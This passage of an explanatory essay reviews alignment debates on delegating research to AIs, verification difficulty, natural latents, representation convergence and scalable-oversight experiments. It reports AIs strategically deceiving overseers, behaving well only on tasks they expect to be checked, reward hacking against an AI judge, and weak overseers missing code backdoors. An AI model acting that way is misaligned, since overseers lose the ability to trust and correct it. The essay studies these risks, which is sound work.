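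Christiano answered that the same argument would apply to documents written by humans, and would imply that almost all human work that looks good is bad. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true". The argument's conclusion also doesn't depend on how skilled the judge is, which he took as a sign that it misses what matters. He thought fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work if they only look briefly, but that good work rapidly becomes easier if they look for a long time and well-informed critics point out holes.

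Christiano did not claim in any of this that checking is easy. In another exchange that year he called it "extremely hard to tell if code has a security problem", and said that what matters for delegation is that a correct report of a problem is quite easy to confirm. He also listed inadequate evaluations as one of the two most important ways that using AIs to supervise other AIs could fail. Wentworth seems to have attributed the wrong claim to Christiano, but he was right that checking is central to Christiano's view. Christiano wrote that how well people can evaluate alignment arguments "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it themselves.

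### One property is enough

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, replied that the post misdescribes Christiano, who thinks, for example, that it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Xu also thought the post moved from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the much stronger claim that all or most of the important ones are.

Wentworth said he didn't need the bolder claim. He argued that if even one property of an AI is both necessary for survival and hard to check, people can't hand over the job of aligning it. His candidates were whether the AI is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as ours do. The last is the translation problem from his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

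Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety requires ten independent properties. Checking gives people 99% confidence in nine of them and 50% in the tenth:

0.99⁹ × 0.50 ≈ 46%

The average confidence is 94%, so checking is easy in general, yet the system is more likely than not to be unsafe. Perfect checks on the nine easy properties would raise the chance that the system is safe to only 50%, while raising confidence in the tenth to 90% would bring that chance to about 82%. Wentworth said he might accept a version of Xu's bolder claim for this reason. People can readily outsource work on the properties that are easy to check, so whichever important one is hard to check becomes the main obstacle.

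Xu answered that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, some of which people can detect. In the example, this would move the tenth property to somewhere above 50%. Xu still thought that builders committed to making a powerful AI would probably fail to find everything that could kill them, but that they could learn how often their training produces deception and stop until they understood it better. Another commenter doubted that AI companies would stop, which is a disagreement more about politics than about checking.

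One critic considered the whole post too vague to use, because it leaves "verification" open to a very wide range of meanings and never explains why difficult checking makes delegation difficult. Wentworth did say that his view was testable, but that testing it would take a lot of resources because the view makes weak claims about many things.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said that only the relative claim matters to his view. He doesn't care whether his refrigerator has hidden flaws unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. He also thought that large organisations often do better than small ones in practice, and that the air conditioner had very little bearing on alignment.

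Shah's case for delegation starts from gradual progress. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as they are and must align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If they failed to align the first AIs, more research by humans alone probably won't save them. If they succeeded, they will do better with the AIs' help. Either way, they may as well delegate if they can't slow AI down.

This is a good argument that people in that position should use the AIs, but it doesn't show that the result will be good. It also leaves out AIs that aren't trying to harm anyone but produce research with mistakes nobody notices. Researchers who understood the subject better might catch those mistakes, so human research could still make a difference. Shah has since compared using AI for alignment research to hiring people, and one risk he lists is that someone's work may look good only because the employer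 is bad at evaluating it. He thinks such risks are more severe with AI but can be managed in a similar way.

### AI critics

Checking may also become easier if AIs help with it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment work at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He allowed for exceptions, such as codes that are easy to create but hard to break.

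Suppose an AI writes a large program, and a person can't find all its bugs. A second AI can point to a line and give an input that makes it fail, and the person only has to confirm the failure. Leike extends this idea in levels. At level one, people can evaluate the work reliably on their own. At level two, they need an assistant that has learned only from level-one tasks. At level three, they use a level-two assistant, and so on. Alignment research that passed at level two would have no flaws that people could confirm once someone pointed them out.

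He acknowledged that the main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. An AI may know better than its trainers which level a task belongs to, and behave well only on tasks it expects them to be able to check. In a separate discussion, Leike also doubted that people without assistance could always avoid accepting bad alignment proposals. But he was optimistic about people and AIs working together, and experiments on human summaries and other tasks have begun to test this view.

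Wentworth objects that fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't show that the work has no others. If an AI reports that a paper is missing an important idea, he can usually confirm it, but he can't confirm a report that nothing is missing. He finds that language models already sometimes approve of his work without mentioning that it contains a serious confusion.

How much this matters probably depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, which people have to evaluate mainly by thinking because experiments and formal proofs don't help much. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, and some alignment research resembles them.

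Wentworth replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. When he looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which the researchers mistook for reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers without revealing the mistake. Carlsmith answered that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably design an experiment to test it. That seems right, but someone or something has to suggest the explanation first.

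In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth accepts that if powerful AI arrives soon, people will have to hand some of the research to AI. He expects human understanding to remain the main limit on the work, because people will have to tell real progress from slop. He therefore plans to keep working mainly on basic theory until very late.

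## Theorems and experiments that test the two deltas

### When one mind's concepts determine another's

The basic theory Wentworth plans to keep working on has already produced a theorem about shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that a variable in its world model will translate into another agent's model, whatever variables the other agent uses.

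Call the agents Alice and Bob, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both can observe. Alice explains what she observes with a latent variable Λ, which she has to infer. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, seeing one part of the world doesn't help her predict the other. Redundancy means she could work out Λ from either part alone. Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for small errors.

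In Wentworth's box of gas, X₁ and X₂ could be the molecules in two well-separated regions. Temperature satisfies the redundancy condition because either region alone gives a very precise estimate of it. It also satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the molecules in the other.

Now suppose that Alice's Λ meets both conditions. Bob can use any latent he likes, as long as it satisfies mediation and his model gives the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ as Alice's does. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's:

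Λ(Alice) = g(Λ(Bob))

This is because any information the two parts share has to go through Bob's latent, and Λ is information they share. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part determines her variable by itself. In this set-up, only natural latents are guaranteed to be translatable.

For example, a coin has either a 30% or a 70% chance of landing heads, each equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know it, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. How well it satisfies redundancy depends on the size of the batches. If you guess the bias from whichever side came up more often in one batch, you will be wrong about 10% of the time with 10 flips per batch (breaking ties at random), and less than once in 10³⁷ attempts with 1,000.

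Suppose Bob has no concept of bias. He memorises the first batch and uses the whole record to predict the second, and his predictions match Alice's. Anyone could read the bias off his record with near certainty if the batches have 1,000 flips, but this translation is unreliable if they have only 10.

This theorem supports the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it might seem to, because it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how long the translation is. Wentworth's imaginary AI that thinks in quantum fields satisfies the theorem, since the fields determine the temperature. But his argument for doom only needs the translation to be too long for people to specify. Wentworth and Lorell do suggest, as an intuition they don't prove, that minds will tend to use natural latents internally. A natural latent contains no more information than any other variable that satisfies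 mediation, so it should suit a predictor that can pass along only limited information.

The assumption of equal predictions also matters, although it only has to hold for the two parts in question. The theorem doesn't cover an AI that predicts much better than people do and needs different concepts to do it, which is what one commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects. It also doesn't show that a natural latent exists for any particular human concept, and many pairs of observations don't have one.

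In principle, the theorem could apply to reflective concepts, which Yudkowsky expects AIs to lack. For example, how hard people find a proof might be a natural latent over two classes of students, if either class's marks reveal the difficulty and the classes have nothing else in common. An AI that predicted students well would then have enough information to recover "easy to understand". But nobody has shown that corrigibility or human values are natural latents, and it is hard to say what X₁ and X₂ would be in either case.

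### Whether trained networks converge

A theorem can't show which concepts training produces, so researchers have compared trained networks. A network represents each picture or piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar items get similar embeddings. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, they found that the more capable ones represented images in more similar ways.

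"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the pictures that the vision model placed nearest, did the same for the caption in the language model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this agreement, even though some of the networks had learned only from images and others only from text.

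But the comparison used only 1,024 pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with collections of up to 15 million. For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car available, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten, so the models do seem to share broad categories.

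That is awkward for Wentworth, because in his argument a goal goes wrong through fine distinctions that people didn't think to check. But an image and its caption also contain different information, and a caption rarely mentions the pose of a car. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the captions make a large difference, with overlap rising above 30% when people wrote detailed ones. More capable language models again matched vision models more closely (a correlation of 0.66). Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data reached about 50%. These comparisons again used 1,024 image-caption pairs, so they don't show that fine distinctions match in a large collection.

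Some measures of similarity also rise with network size, even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but much less so in how close they place them.

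Translation between models is closer to what Wentworth needs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both. The program learned to produce embeddings that resembled the second model's own and that roughly matched the originals when translated back. For the kind of text used in training, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the program's translation between 82% and 100% of the time.

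On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of models but stayed at 100% for another pair whose embeddings had been similar from the start. Wentworth worries about this kind of failure, where a translation works on familiar material but breaks on unfamiliar material. Here the cause may be the translator, which had seen no medical records in training, rather than the models' concepts.

All of these studies compare AIs with one another, and the AIs learned from pictures or text that people made. The results are good evidence about systems like today's, but much weaker evidence about every mind that might study the same world. None of the studies tests reflective concepts separately. They mostly test the part of the world where Yudkowsky already expected some overlap.

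### Features in GPT-4

A more direct approach is to look for human concepts inside a language model. Just before Wentworth's post, Anthropic and OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders on language models. These break a network's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought the results were "pretty conclusive" evidence for Wentworth, because most of the features looked like obvious human concepts.

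The lead researcher on OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 replied that people were overrating how explainable the features are. A feature that seems to mean "stop" should be active whenever the word is used in that sense. The researchers had found a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, that seemed to do this. But it was inactive for most instances of "stop" and turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". Other features were active on some words in financial news and not others, for no reason anyone could find. The examples that activate a feature most strongly often make it look much easier to explain than it is.

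The features also left out most of what GPT-4 was doing. A reconstruction using 16 million of them performed only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A commenter who cited this figure in a separate reply called the results weak evidence in either direction.

The original commenter conceded that the evidence was preliminary, but thought no one would expect to find it inside something "utterly alien". A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was related to ones for Alcatraz, San Francisco and tourist destinations. The commenter seems right, and the evidence counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's claim about GPT-3. But it doesn't show that the model contains the concepts people would need for alignment in a usable form, or that those concepts would survive a large increase in capability.

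### Pointing a model at a concept

Yudkowsky located more of the disagreement in pointing, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports relevant findings. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

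Advising someone else is quite different from deciding what to do oneself, so it is encouraging that the training carried over. This suggests that the models apply some of the same concepts in both situations. But Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

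Together, these findings look more like the world Cora expects in the first section's example than the one Ben expects. Claude can discuss honesty well, but getting it to behave honestly everywhere is still unsolved. Wentworth and Yudkowsky both expected training to be unreliable in this way, so the findings don't favor either one's view. They count more against the hope that training would be enough. Neither finding tests Wentworth's idea of retargeting the search.

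### Weak judges and strong models

The evidence on checking is easier to relate to the dispute, because researchers can run tests in which the checker is weaker than the system it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a game and rates the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. The paper also covers chains of oversight, similar to the levels Leike proposed, in which each AI helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one.

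| Game | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These are estimates from a model fitted to the games, and they fall further for stronger systems. They are strong evidence against the claim that people could check everything safety depends on well enough to rely on the answer, at least by these methods and with a gap in ability this large, since someone who misses nine backdoors out of ten can't safely run the code. The estimates don't refute Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing, because the weaker player might do even worse at producing the work.

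Debate did best, but the games differ in so many ways that the arguing may not be the reason. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* isolates the effect of arguing better. This 2026 study used an AI judge's verdicts to train another AI, which risks teaching that AI to please the judge without being right. The experimenters weakened the judge, then varied how much of a debate it saw. The judge did better when a second AI criticised the first one's answer, and better still when the first could reply. With the reply, training under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as training under the normal judge without the reply.

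So how hard an answer is to check doesn't depend only on the task, and help from AI can make up for some of a judge's weakness. It may also matter whether the judge is a person or an AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in front of people with no expertise in the subject and in front of various weaker AIs. Only the people corrected their judgments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a better result for small AI judges, using a critic that had to decide whether it agreed with an answer before the debate began. If the first result holds up more widely, it is a reason to keep people in long chains of oversight rather than rely on AIs alone.

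To score experiments like these, researchers need to know whether the judge was right, so they use questions with known answers or games with clear winners. Wentworth worries mostly about mistakes that nobody has noticed, and researchers can't count those with experiments of this kind.

### Proofs and open-ended research

Mathematics provided a very strong example of easy checking in 2026. In November, OpenAI's AI systems disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a long-standing claim about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes (Huiberts 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People only have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about. They don't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the argument.

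Stating a famous conjecture precisely is fairly easy, because mathematicians have already agreed on what it says. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* wondered whether people could ask AIs for proofs that their alignment work is sound. Wentworth answered a similar question with the example of hiring someone to write part of an app. He said that software can in principle prove that the code does what the client wants, but that stating what the client wants precisely enough takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the proof's assumptions. The proofs of 2026 do not answer this objection.

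AI models have done less well at research that has no agreed statement to prove. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

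That last finding is a problem for the plan of using AIs as critics, since a critic with this bias would approve bad research that resembles its own. But it is also evidence that Epoch's staff could tell which work was better. Human grading also showed a difference that automatic tests missed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet Astra scored 17 points lower when people graded the work. This supports Christiano's view that people who know a subject can judge work in it, and Wentworth's view that a convenient check can miss what matters. However, Epoch's staff already knew how to do the work they were judging, which won't be true of research beyond human ability.

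### The prediction about algorithms

Wentworth's prediction of a jump in AI efficiency is falsifiable. He expects a gain of several orders of magnitude, even without a new kind of AI, shortly after AIs can "autonomously develop, analyze and code numerical algorithms better than humans". The same performance would then take perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation.

AIs have begun to meet part of the condition by developing and analysing numerical algorithms better than people had. Huiberts also describes an AI-generated method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits. The method settled one of the biggest open questions in optimisation. According to Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, OpenAI proved in the same month that the Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) operations in a standard model of computation.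 The usual method takes about n log n.

Results like these needn't make anything much faster, though. For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new Fourier method would be roughly 4.5 times faster if its constant factors were no larger. The proof rules out doing fundamentally better within that model. So, at least in this case, people had not overlooked an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

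In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two accounts may reflect different periods, and neither gives a figure for algorithmic efficiency.

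Wentworth's condition therefore seems to hold for some theoretical work, but only since autumn 2026, and DeepMind's October figures suggest that it didn't yet hold for everyday engineering. It is too early to say that his prediction has failed. A commenter on his post also expected AIs to make many of these improvements before they could work autonomously, which would spread out the gains and make the prediction harder to test. If AIs start writing such code without help and efficiency rises only gradually over the following year or two, that would be good evidence against Wentworth. A sudden jump would be weaker evidence for him, because it could also happen if people could recognise better algorithms but hadn't been clever enough to find them.
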